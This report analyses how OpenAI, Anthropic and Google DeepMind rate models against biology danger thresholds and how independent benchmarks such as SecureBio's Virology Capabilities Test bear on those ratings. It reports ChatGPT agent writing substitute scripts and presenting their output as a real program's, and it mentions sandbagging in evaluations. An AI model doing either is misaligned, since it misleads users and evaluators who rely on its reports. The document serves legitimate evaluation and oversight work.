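# Independent benchmarking of released AI models as a check on developers' danger-threshold claims

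## What a developer claims when it places a model below or above a danger threshold

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety policies built around capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a predefined level of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. With most major releases, the companies also publish a system card (or model card) that reports how the new model did under the policy. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, dates the first version of its policy to September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its own that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, according to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

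The company that writes the threshold also runs most of the tests and decides whether its own model has crossed it. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, note that this arguably gives a company reason to test too little or understate the danger, since a finding of danger brings extra work. Outside groups provide a partial check. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, writes and runs tests of laboratory knowledge. Epoch AI runs fixed sets of questions on many companies' models, and the research organisation METR measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. Their results can be compared with a company's judgment only once it is clear what that judgment claims, which varies more than the companies' shared vocabulary suggests.

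### The thresholds in biology

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it meaningfully helps novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) create known threats. The baseline is what a novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. Help therefore counts toward High even if a novice could now get it just as easily from a competitor's model. Competitors' models matter only at a later step. If another company releases an equally dangerous system with weaker protections, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the other company, and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

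A model reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's most serious class. It also qualifies if, when connected to laboratory tools, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI says that High capabilities could widen existing paths to severe harm, while Critical capabilities could open new ones.

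A High rating requires OpenAI to secure the model against theft and to have working safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company. A Critical rating requires OpenAI to stop further development until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level.

Anthropic's best-known term, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), refers to a set of protections, though people often use it for the danger that triggers them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* divides these protections into a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft. Under plans Anthropic published in October 2024, the deployment standard combines access controls, real-time filters on questions and answers, slower monitoring of past conversations, and a fast response to newly found ways around the filters. Ho and Berg describe the threshold that triggers ASL-3 protections as a model's ability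 to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Later Anthropic documents use two separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one of which, CB-1, covers known weapons. In *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, the CB-1 wording still refers to a user with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and requires that the weapon have serious potential for catastrophic damage. It does not specify a baseline, whereas OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. In its trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic measured the model's help against what people managed with the internet alone.

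CB-2 covers novel weapons. Until May 2026, it described a model that assists expert-backed teams with moderate resources. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model now crosses the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but the new text seems to require a more capable model, so "CB-2 not crossed" may not mean the same thing before and after the change.

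Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path if nobody added protections. If a model reaches a critical capability level for misuse, the company must bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level before external release and judge the security around the model adequate. The 2026 version adds a lower tier, tracked capability levels, for significant but less than severe harms. Ho and Berg find that the three companies' entry-level biology thresholds in 2025 were much alike. Each described meaningful help to people with few resources and a moderate scientific background.

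No definition here contains a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, points out that High could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Two careful people could therefore accept every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether it meets the threshold. OpenAI may yet resolve this ambiguity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework, though OpenAI's November 2026 system card still uses High and Critical.

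### The forms a judgment takes

The simplest judgment is that a model has not reached a threshold. OpenAI placed o3, its reasoning model of April 2025, "below the High capability threshold", as quoted by BGR. A model below a threshold may be far below it or only just below it. The web-research tool described in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which ran on an early version of o3, was only just below. OpenAI rated it Medium in biology and added that several tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Two months later, the company removed Low and Medium from its framework. Since then, readers have been able to tell how far below High a model is only if the system card provides that information separately.

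"Cannot be ruled out" describes what a company knows about whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic made this kind of claim about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it activated the ASL-3 protections without having established that the model met the threshold. A company can also decide to treat a threshold as reached as a precaution. OpenAI did so with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a browser and a terminal, applying the High safeguards while conceding that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help novices. Companies often do both, because the doubt is the reason for the caution.

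The strongest claim is that the model has reached the threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 finding that both GPT-6.2 models meet the High threshold in biology and chemistry. Some claims are less certain, and *CB Threat Models* gives "likely crossed" for Claude Mythos Preview and CB-1. Developers also make forecasts about future models, as OpenAI did in June 2025 when it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology.

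A developer may make several of these claims about the same model over time. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, and attributed the change to further evidence and tests.

The form of a developer's claim determines how an outside result can affect it. Good evidence that a model has a dangerous ability contradicts a claim that the threshold was "not reached". The same evidence is consistent with a claim that the ability "cannot be ruled out" and, if anything, suggests that the claim was too mild. Only a convincing demonstration that the model lacks the ability would overturn that claim. A precautionary rating is even harder to refute because the developer has made no claim about the model's ability. If an outsider finds little danger in the model,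 the precaution may have been unnecessary, but the developer allowed for that from the start.

If a company demands positive evidence before it declares a threshold crossed, every gap in measurement favours the conclusion that the model is below the threshold. The news site gentic.news makes this argument about Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, which by Anthropic's account met CB-1 but fell short of CB-2. The argument seems right in general but weaker in this case, because the site also reports that Anthropic introduced protections in response to both thresholds.

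### Who tests, and with what access

Before release, the developer can test a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals. Refusals are scored as wrong answers, so they can make a model seem less capable than it is. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that hardly ever refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. Such efforts to draw out a model's capabilities are called elicitation.

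Outside testers join this stage by invitation. OpenAI commits to inviting them when it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and when that is "available and feasible". SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes what one invited tester received. SecureBio had one version of the model with the biology filters switched off, another with no biological safeguards, and others with the full protections that customers would have. It had 18 days for the whole assessment, from gaining access on 26 October 2026 to delivering its final report on 13 November, and updated versions of the model arrived partway through. SecureBio delivered its first findings on 30 October. There was still time for it to report a weakness in the refusals and for OpenAI to supply a corrected version before releasing the model on 17 November. The public summary appeared on 2 December,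 two weeks after release.

In post-release benchmarking, a group runs a fixed set of questions or tasks on a model already on sale. The group needs no permission and has no launch date to meet. It can also put identical questions to every company's models. Ho and Berg found such comparisons rare in the companies' own reports, which, outside a few public tests, seldom show how one company's model does on another company's evaluation. However, the group has only the commercial product, with its refusals and filters, and none of the developer's internal results.

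A refusal-corrected score accounts for refusals by measuring accuracy only on the questions the model answered. SecureBio uses this score but cautions that it does not describe how much help a user would get with the model's full protections in place. Also, if a model refuses mainly the most hazardous questions, the score reflects its ability on the milder ones, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether those are also easier.

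Even an honest comparison can mislead if the developer and the independent tester used different configurations of the model. OpenAI warned in its deep research system card that the released model's results could differ from the published ones, depending on its final parameters and the instructions OpenAI puts before every conversation.

### From score to rating

A developer makes two judgments to get from a test score to safeguards. It first uses the score to infer uplift, which is how much better people would do a dangerous task with the model than with the stated baseline. It then compares that uplift with the definition of the threshold and issues a rating, which determines the safeguards.

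At both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a test score above a preset line does not by itself settle a model's rating. OpenAI starts with automated tests and gives each an "indicative threshold", a score fixed beforehand as a sign that the model may have crossed the danger threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or outside evaluations, and it decides based on all the evidence and how far it trusts the tests. The company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations on safeguards. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds that a model should trigger before it reaches the critical level. If the company then concludes that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may reset the alert.

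A hypothetical example shows where an outsider can disagree. A developer reports that its new model correctly answered 60 of 200 questions (30%) on laboratory troubleshooting, while human specialists average 40%. The developer infers that the model would give novices little help, and rates it below the threshold.

After release, an outside group runs the same 200 questions. The model refuses 40 and gets 88 of the other 160 right, a refusal-corrected score of 55%. Even if every refusal counts as wrong, the score is 44% (88 of 200), which still contradicts the developer's reported score. The developer may have tested an earlier version or elicited the model's capabilities poorly, so the contradiction doesn't necessarily mean that anyone misreported. But the reported score no longer supports the developer's inference about the danger threshold, and the developer should provide a new one.

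Now suppose that the developer had reported 55% all along and argued that good answers on paper would not help a novice do the lab work. The outsiders can check that argument with a trial with people, but not by repeating the test. They give 50 novices the model and another 50 only internet search, and set them all a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. Twenty of the first group (40%) finish, compared with eight of the second (16%). This result casts doubt on the developer's argument but does not change the 55% score.

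The developer might also accept the trial and still keep its rating. It could argue that a gap of 24 percentage points is not "meaningful", or that supplying a laboratory removed the hardest part of the job. The outsiders could read the same definition and rate the model High. The two sides would then disagree about the rating itself, and more testing would not settle what "meaningful" means. They could also disagree about the baseline. If the definition compares the model with the tools of 2021, a control group that searches the web in 2026 may already be reading answers written by AI, and the trial would then understate the uplift over the 2021 tools.

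Most post-release benchmarking checks only the first step in this chain, the test score. A benchmark score can directly contradict another score on the same questions, but it is much weaker evidence about the inference drawn from that score, and it affects the rating only through that inference. Benchmarking can also reveal that two companies' models score alike even though the companies rate them differently, in which case the companies must differ on at least one of the later steps. The choice of test also matters, because OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for High and for Critical in biology, and a result on help for novices leaves the question of novel weapons largely open.

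### Low scores reassure more than high scores alarm

Ho and Berg argue that a low score on biology benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is "highly ambiguous". They reason that written questions cover only part of what making a weapon involves, and probably an easier part. A model that cannot spot the fault in a described experiment is unlikely to guide a beginner through a real one. Even if the model can spot it, the beginner still needs equipment, materials, time and the manual skill that comes from practice, which benchmarks don't test.

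A score can also be artificially high if a model searches the web and finds a published answer key. OpenAI discusses this problem at length in the deep research system card.

A low score is reassuring only if the test brought out the model's full ability. Refusals can lower a score, so a low score from a commercial product that refuses half the questions offers hardly any reassurance. Weak elicitation can also lower a score. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought serious underestimation unlikely. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later get out of a model. Its framework also covers sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in tests than it would in real use. In that case, OpenAI either overcomes the effect or assumes a cautious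 upper estimate of the model's ability.

The asymmetry also makes a claim of "not reached" harder for a developer to defend as scores rise. While models fail the tests, the developer can cite those failures as evidence. Once models match or beat human specialists on them, it has to argue from the harder steps that the tests leave out, where there is less evidence and conclusions depend more on personal judgment. Anthropic described the same difficulty in February 2026 for its threshold on automated AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

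## OpenAI's o3 and the Virology Capabilities Test

In its system card of 16 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) judged that o3 did not reach the High threshold in biology. Within a week, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which o3 scored about twice as high as human virologists. OpenAI already knew that its models beat experts on questions like these, but it never explained why o3 was still below High. It can be criticised for that omission, but the VCT result does not show that its judgement was wrong.

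### How SecureBio built the test

Experiments with viruses often fail for reasons that no textbook covers. Researchers learn those reasons at the bench or from colleagues, and biologists call this know-how tacit knowledge. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how SecureBio tried to measure whether AI models have it. Seth Donoughe, a research scientist at SecureBio, described a typical question to the journalist Andrew Chow in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. Someone has been growing a particular virus in a given cell type, under specified conditions and for a specified time, and something has gone wrong. The test-taker must identify the most likely cause.

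SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience and an average of just under six. Sixty-eight of them together wrote more than 500 questions, drawing on their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question under double-blind conditions. SecureBio also had non-experts try the questions with web search, and discarded any that the non-experts could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

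The questions cover virology methods that could serve both medicine and weapons, along with some closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous to include.

SecureBio gave each virologist in the human comparison questions from the areas they said they knew best. The virologists had not written or reviewed the questions they answered, according to *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an AI Frontiers article by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*, a short announcement of the test, adds that they could use the internet. These conditions favour the humans. A virologist who works on influenza would lose no marks for knowing little about herpesviruses, while a model had to answer every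 question.

The web-search step makes the VCT more relevant than most biology tests to OpenAI's High threshold, which uses 2021 tools as its baseline. Non-experts got stuck on the remaining questions even with a search engine, so a model that answers one supplies something they could not find on their own. But the same step may exaggerate a model's lead over the experts. SecureBio removed questions that people could look up but describes no similar step for questions that models found easy, so the remaining questions may be harder for people in particular.

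### The April 2025 results

The virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, the highest of any model, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9% in its June 2024 version and 33.6% in its October 2024 version. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #52* reports that all but one of the leading models beat the human average.

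SecureBio also compared each model with each virologist on the questions that virologist had answered. o3 beat 94% of the virologists, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat 75%. AI Frontiers also reports 89% for o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, and 53% for the older GPT-4o. These percentages are less reliable than the averages, because someone who answers only a few questions can score well or badly by luck. SecureBio notes in a later report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that specialists often answer only part of a test.

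The earliest model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. The public had therefore been using a model with this ability for 14 months before anyone published a test that could show it. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* cites the delay as a reason for more rigorous testing before launch. The delay also shows a limit of outside benchmarking as a check on developers, because a test can correct a developer's judgment only once it exists, and this one took dozens of specialists to write.

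### What OpenAI had already measured

OpenAI had been using SecureBio's questions since at least December 2024. Its *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that o1 scored 59% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, 18 points above GPT-4o. The o3 card describes a set of 350 SecureBio questions as fully held out, meaning that no model should have seen them in training. This set probably overlaps heavily with the VCT, since both consist of practical virology problems, many with images.

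The virology questions were one of four biology tests in the o3 card, all of them sets of written questions.

| Test | Format | Human baseline | o3's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating a biological threat | Long written answers, marked by an AI model | None reported | Above 20% at each of five stages, for the helpful-only version |
| SecureBio's virology troubleshooting | 350 questions, one choice each | 40% (average) | Above the baseline |
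| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 108 short written answers | 54% (consensus), 42% (median) | Below 54%; above 42% only for the helpful-only version with web browsing |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 80% (consensus), 63% (80th percentile) | Between 63% and 80% |

The long-form questions cover the creation of a biological threat from the first idea to its release. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous pathogens. The version of o3 intended for release consistently refused the operational planning steps, so only the helpful-only version's results indicate the model's ability. OpenAI noted that the test was reaching saturation, where models score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

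In April 2025, OpenAI reported that every model it tested on the virology questions beat the expert average of 40%. That included GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, which must have scored about 41% if o1's 59% was 18 points higher.

Only the ProtocolQA results clearly favoured the humans. The questions come from a set published by FutureHouse, a research organisation, and each presents a common laboratory protocol with a serious error introduced. The model must use a description of what happened in the lab to propose a fix. OpenAI changed the questions from multiple-choice to open-ended to make the test harder and more realistic, and 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory work supplied the baselines. Only one version of o3 beat the median scientist. That version could browse the web, and OpenAI warned that online discussion of the published questions might have helped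 the models.

The tacit knowledge questions were also written with Gryphon and had never been published. OpenAI says the answers are obscure to anyone who has not worked in the field or tried the protocol. For o1, OpenAI had compared models with the median expert, who scored 57% on this test, and every model scored higher. The o3 card instead compares models with the expert at the 80th percentile, and nearly every model beat that score too.

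From these results, OpenAI concluded that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It had said the same of o1 in December, when it rated this ability Medium. In the o3 card, OpenAI repeated its warning from the deep research card that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, and added that it expected models to cross the threshold in the near future.

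In the o1 card, OpenAI's main argument about novices was that models do not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because the work requires hands-on laboratory skills that models cannot replace. The biology section of the o3 card omits this argument and does not offer another. It also covers fewer kinds of evidence, although OpenAI considered o3 closer to the threshold than o1. The o1 card lists ten biology and chemistry evaluations, including a week of sessions in which six biologists worked through threat questions with the model, and 34 scenarios in which outside specialists probed whether it could help design novel weapons.

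Two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, also had early access to o3 for biology tests. The card names both but gives no findings from either, though it summarises results from three other outside groups, which tested o3's autonomy, tendency to deceive, and hacking ability. The card's only biology results therefore come from OpenAI's own four tests.

### Why experts scored 40% on one version and 22% on the other

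Most of the gap between OpenAI's human baseline of 40% and SecureBio's 22.1% could come from scoring rather than from differences between the groups of experts. OpenAI used a single-choice format, in which the test-taker picks one answer. The VCT scores come from what SecureBio calls a multiple-response format, which requires test-takers to select all the correct answers and gives no credit for a partial answer.

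Suppose that a question lists five statements about a failed experiment, any number of which may be true, and gives credit only for judging all five correctly. If the judgments are independent, an expert who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time would get credit on 22% of such questions (0.74⁵), and a model that does so 85% of the time would get credit on 44% (0.85⁵). These are almost exactly the average VCT scores of the virologists and o3.

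On a single-choice question with one true statement and four false ones, the same expert would score 46% and the same model 65%. The expert recognises the true statement 74% of the time, but each false statement also has a 26% chance of looking true, so the expert often has to guess between two or more candidates. When the true statement looks true, the expert picks it about 60% of the time on average, and 0.74 × 0.60 gives 44%. Occasionally no statement looks true and the expert guesses among all five, which adds a little under two points. The same calculation gives the model's 65%.

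| Format | Imaginary expert | Imaginary model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the one true statement | 46% | 65% | 20% |
| Select every true statement | 22% | 44% | 3% |

The expert and the model each know the same amount in both rows, but the expert's score halves, and the model's score goes from about 1.4 times the expert's to twice it. This is only an illustration, because real judgments are not independent and real questions vary in length, but the single-choice results are close to what OpenAI reported (40% for the human average, 59% for o1). OpenAI and SecureBio could have tested people of equal ability and got these two baselines.

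o3's 43.8% on the VCT therefore does not mean that it did worse than o1, which scored 59% on OpenAI's version. Likewise, "twice as good as the experts" describes the result under one way of scoring. In the example, the model's advantage on a single statement is only 11 percentage points. Which description is more useful depends on how people would use the model. All-or-nothing scoring is more realistic if one bad piece of advice ruins an experiment, but partly correct advice is still quite useful if the user can try again the following week.

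Scores also change when a test asks for written answers. On the original multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, AI Frontiers reports that o3 scored 78% and human experts 79%. On OpenAI's open-ended version, the median expert scored 42%. Different experts took the two versions, so the format may not explain the whole drop. Still, the same model could score 78% on the multiple-choice version and below 42% on the open-ended one.

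The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert score of 21.1% on the VCT's text-only questions, so images do not seem to explain why virologists scored so low on the test.

That is almost the same as their average on the full test, although the Beam report gives a total of 279 questions and may describe a different version.

### Doubts about the test itself

Experts averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, which is surprisingly low and suggests that the answer key may be wrong. Each answer in the key is one that a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concedes that individual experts were worse at finding this consensus than it had expected. Its explanation is that models have learned from papers, patents and online forums across the whole field, so they reproduce something like the combined judgment of many specialists, while any one specialist knows only part of it.

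This explanation is plausible, and the scoring makes the experts' results look worse than they are. In the example above, an expert who scores 22% still agrees with the key on about three statements out of four. Models also could not do well if the key were arbitrary, because they would have no way to guess it. But the VCT measures agreement with a consensus, and only laboratory work can show whether that consensus is right about what would rescue a particular experiment.

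SecureBio also found a few cases in which AI models consistently gave answers that differed from the answer key. Either the models made the same mistake, or the key was wrong and the test understated their ability. SecureBio took these cases as a sign that expert opinion may stop being a reliable standard for grading models as they improve. It has since revised the test as VCT-v2.

SecureBio says the VCT does not measure how hazardous a model is, since every technique in it is a standard method that researchers use daily for beneficial work. It argues that the results still matter because advice on a harmless method applies equally to a dangerous one. That seems right for shared techniques such as growing a virus in cells. The VCT provides little evidence about steps specific to weapons, such as producing a pathogen in quantity or spreading it, which OpenAI's long-form questions do cover.

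There was also little sign in April 2025 that high-scoring models were changing laboratory work. SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model this good at VCT-like problems would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains, but none said they used such models in their work. This may only mean that habits change slowly, but it left the practical value of the models' advice untested.

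### Whether the results contradict OpenAI's rating

OpenAI and SecureBio both found that models beat experts at virology troubleshooting, and OpenAI had reported this before the VCT came out. According to Chow, the researchers sent their results to the major AI companies months before publication. When he asked OpenAI for a response, it did not dispute the findings and pointed to its safeguards. It cited a thousand-hour exercise in which testers tried to get dangerous biological help and OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked 98.7% of the unsafe conversations.

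That answer is relevant to how much risk o3 posed to the public, but it doesn't support the rating, which concerns what a model can do before safeguards.

The VCT added two things to what OpenAI had published, though neither changes the direction of OpenAI's own result. It tested experts on their own specialties, so unfamiliarity with the subject can't explain the models' lead. It also tested several companies' models on the same questions. Ho and Berg note that benchmarks are the only kind of biological risk test in use that allows easy numerical comparison between companies and over time.

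The remaining dispute was over how much a novice gains from a model that troubleshoots better than an expert. The best defence of OpenAI's published rating is the company's December 2024 argument that models cannot replace hands-on skills. The VCT weakens this argument but does not refute it. Virologists learn partly from experience why a culture has failed, and o3 could often supply that knowledge, but the VCT does not test manual skill.

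SecureBio partly accepts the objection that novices would not know enough to ask questions as detailed as the VCT's. But it argues that manuals, tutorials and the AI models themselves can get a beginner far enough to get stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems on which virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced help. This is a reasonable argument about where help would be valuable, but it assumes that beginners can carry out the advice. SecureBio said that studies of whether AI help improves results in real laboratories were still to come.

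Hendrycks and Hiscott went further in AI Frontiers, arguing that companies were setting their levels of concern so high that real virologists, who have the skills to cause serious harm, would fall below them. A score can't show that a model is safe if a dangerous person would get a lower one. This is a strong objection to using the virology questions as evidence that o3 was below High. It is a weaker argument that o3 was above High, because a virologist who scores 22% also has years of practice and access to a laboratory, which a novice with o3 lacks.

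The researchers behind the VCT mostly called for restrictions on access, which a company could adopt without changing a model's rating. SecureBio suggested that public models should not give expert guidance on the methods most useful for mass harm, such as detailed instructions for culturing the most dangerous organisms. The Center for AI Safety wanted companies to reserve such help for researchers at institutions with proper safety rules. OpenAI's position was similar, since it expected to cross the threshold soon and had already added protections. But because o3 was rated below High, OpenAI's framework did not require a Safeguards Report, which sets out the company's protections and why they are sufficient. Within months, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT agent as High.

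### The missing explanation

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, made the most direct criticism of the o3 card in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He complained that OpenAI did not say how it got from its four test results to its conclusion, how it thought scores translated into uplift, or what result would have changed its mind. He thought the results seemed to suggest that o3 had dangerous abilities and certainly did not rule them out.

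He slightly overstates the evidence when he writes that o3 matched or substantially beat the expert baseline on every test after the long-form questions. On ProtocolQA, every version fell short of the expert consensus and only one beat the expert median. His main point still holds. The model did not clearly fail any of the four tests, so none of them could rule out a dangerous ability, and even GPT-4o had outscored the average expert on the virology questions.

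OpenAI may well have had a rule for rating a model High, since it sets indicative thresholds for its automated tests in advance. But for o3 it published neither those thresholds nor its Safety Advisory Group's reasoning. A reader of the o3 card could guess that the company was waiting for a model to beat the consensus of experts, because no version of o3 did so on either test with a consensus baseline. That rule would fit o3's rating, but so would several others, only some of which would have made the next model High.

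Stein-Perlman made similar complaints about other developers. He wrote that Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human scores, and that Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant. He also argued that companies often fail to bring out their models' full ability. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the same model. Google DeepMind raised its score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked, and Anthropic had cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. The examples still show that choices about method can change a result by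 a factor of two or more, so a report that omits those choices is hard to check.

Nobody replied to the post on OpenAI's behalf. One commenter defended high thresholds, arguing that real work requires long-term memory and continuous learning, which current tests do not, so a high score overstates how useful a model would be. This is a fair reason to set thresholds high, but it doesn't justify keeping them secret, and the commenter agreed that Anthropic's lack of openness about its reasoning was a problem.

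About three months after the companies had last denied that their models had dangerous abilities, Stein-Perlman wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which makes the Grok models, now all said their most powerful models might have dangerous abilities in biology. A company that says this has to show that its safeguards work, because it can no longer argue that its models are too weak to be dangerous.

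## ChatGPT agent and GPT-5: OpenAI begins treating its models as High

On 17 July 2025, three months after placing o3 below High in biology, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High. It did the same with GPT-5 on 7 August. Neither model did much better than o3 on most of the biology tests, and OpenAI said both times that it had no definitive evidence of a dangerous ability. The rating seems to have changed mainly because OpenAI had become less willing to place a model below High when the evidence was uncertain.

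### The forecasts of February and June

When OpenAI rated its deep research tool Medium in February, the tool already beat human specialists on SecureBio's virology questions. The released version scored 55%, and a version without the final safety training scored 62%, against an expert average of 40%. On the written-answer version of ProtocolQA, the tool scored 27% or 28%, depending on whether it could browse the web, well below the median scientist's 42%. OpenAI expected its models to cross the High threshold "in the near future".

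OpenAI's warning of 18 June was firmer. The company now expected upcoming models to reach High, though it gave no date and no new test results. It said it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be, and conceded that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach that level. He worried that novices would copy threats experts already knew, and did not think models could yet create new ones.

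### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company treated the agent as High because it was slightly more capable than earlier models, which were already close to the threshold. OpenAI reasoned that several recent improvements could together push a model over the threshold, even if each looked minor. It did not name any test that the agent passed and o3 failed. Fortune (2025) omitted this caution when it reported that the classification means the model can meaningfully help novices.

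On OpenAI's own tests, the agent performed much like o3. Its helpful-only version scored no higher than earlier models on the virology questions, even with web access. On the tacit knowledge questions the agent, like o3, scored between the 80th-percentile expert and the expert consensus. The agent got the highest score on ProtocolQA but was still below the median scientist. In April, one version of o3 had scored 43%, above that median. OpenAI had since done more to exclude answers found online, and o3's score had fallen below the median too, so the evidence for High from this test was weaker in July than in April.

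Eight people from SecureBio tried the helpful-only agent before release. They found it about as good as o3 on most tasks, but better on those that require finding and combining several sources. On 15 VCT questions that o3 usually got wrong, the agent also failed. The clearest gain came on World-Class Biology, SecureBio's test of expertise that few scientists have. On ten questions that depended on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If all ten questions were equally hard, a model no better than o3 would get four or more right about one time in twenty. The gain is probably real, but SecureBio had picked questions on which searching helps most.

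The agent was also unreliable. Partway through SecureBio's testing, it began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length, and it scored below o3 on samples from two other tests. When it couldn't install a protein-design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's. Two SecureBio virologists who spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from it were still concerned, because it could handle background, experimental design and laboratory instructions in a single request. They thought this gave a clearer path to harm than earlier models had.

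Seven experts invited by OpenAI came closest to addressing the High threshold. Each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version and judged how much it would help people at different skill levels. They expected large benefits for graduate students and for researchers with laboratory experience in other fields. They thought an undergraduate with some biology would still lack practical skill and judgment, but they worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying. The agent's mistakes could also set someone with moderate experience back by months. An undergraduate with some biology is close to OpenAI's definition of a novice, so the experts' view fits a model near the threshold better than one well past it.

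OpenAI also ran a trial with novices, who used a near-final product with its protections switched on. Contractors trained in technical fields other than biology answered long questions about producing and using a biological agent. They took one quiz with search engines and other ordinary resources, and another with ChatGPT agent as well. On the quiz about abrin, a toxin, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the quiz about anthrax, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. Given the margins of error, the agent could have raised scores by up to about 15 points on the abrin quiz and 11 on the anthrax quiz. Because the protections were on, the trial provides little evidence of how much the underlying model would help.

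### GPT-5

Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave a different reason for the same treatment. The rating applied to gpt-5-thinking, the model GPT-5 uses for harder problems. OpenAI wrote that this model "remains on the cusp" of being able to help novices, and that the company was applying the High safeguards "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates".

SecureBio tested GPT-5 before release and reported o3's scores on the same tests.

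| SecureBio's test | Human experts | o3 | GPT-5 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.6% | 42.0% | 41.4% | −0.6 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | Not reported | 44.8% | 46.0% | +1.2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 30.8% | 58.3% | 53.7% | −4.6 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.4% | 49.2% | 48.0% | −1.2 |
| World-Class Biology | Not reported | 44.1% | 47.6% | +3.5 |

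Each model score is an average of ten runs. Given how much the runs varied, only the drop on the pathogen test and the rise on World-Class Biology are clearly more than noise. The drop is arguably more relevant to the High threshold, because the pathogen test covers practical work with dangerous organisms that infect people.

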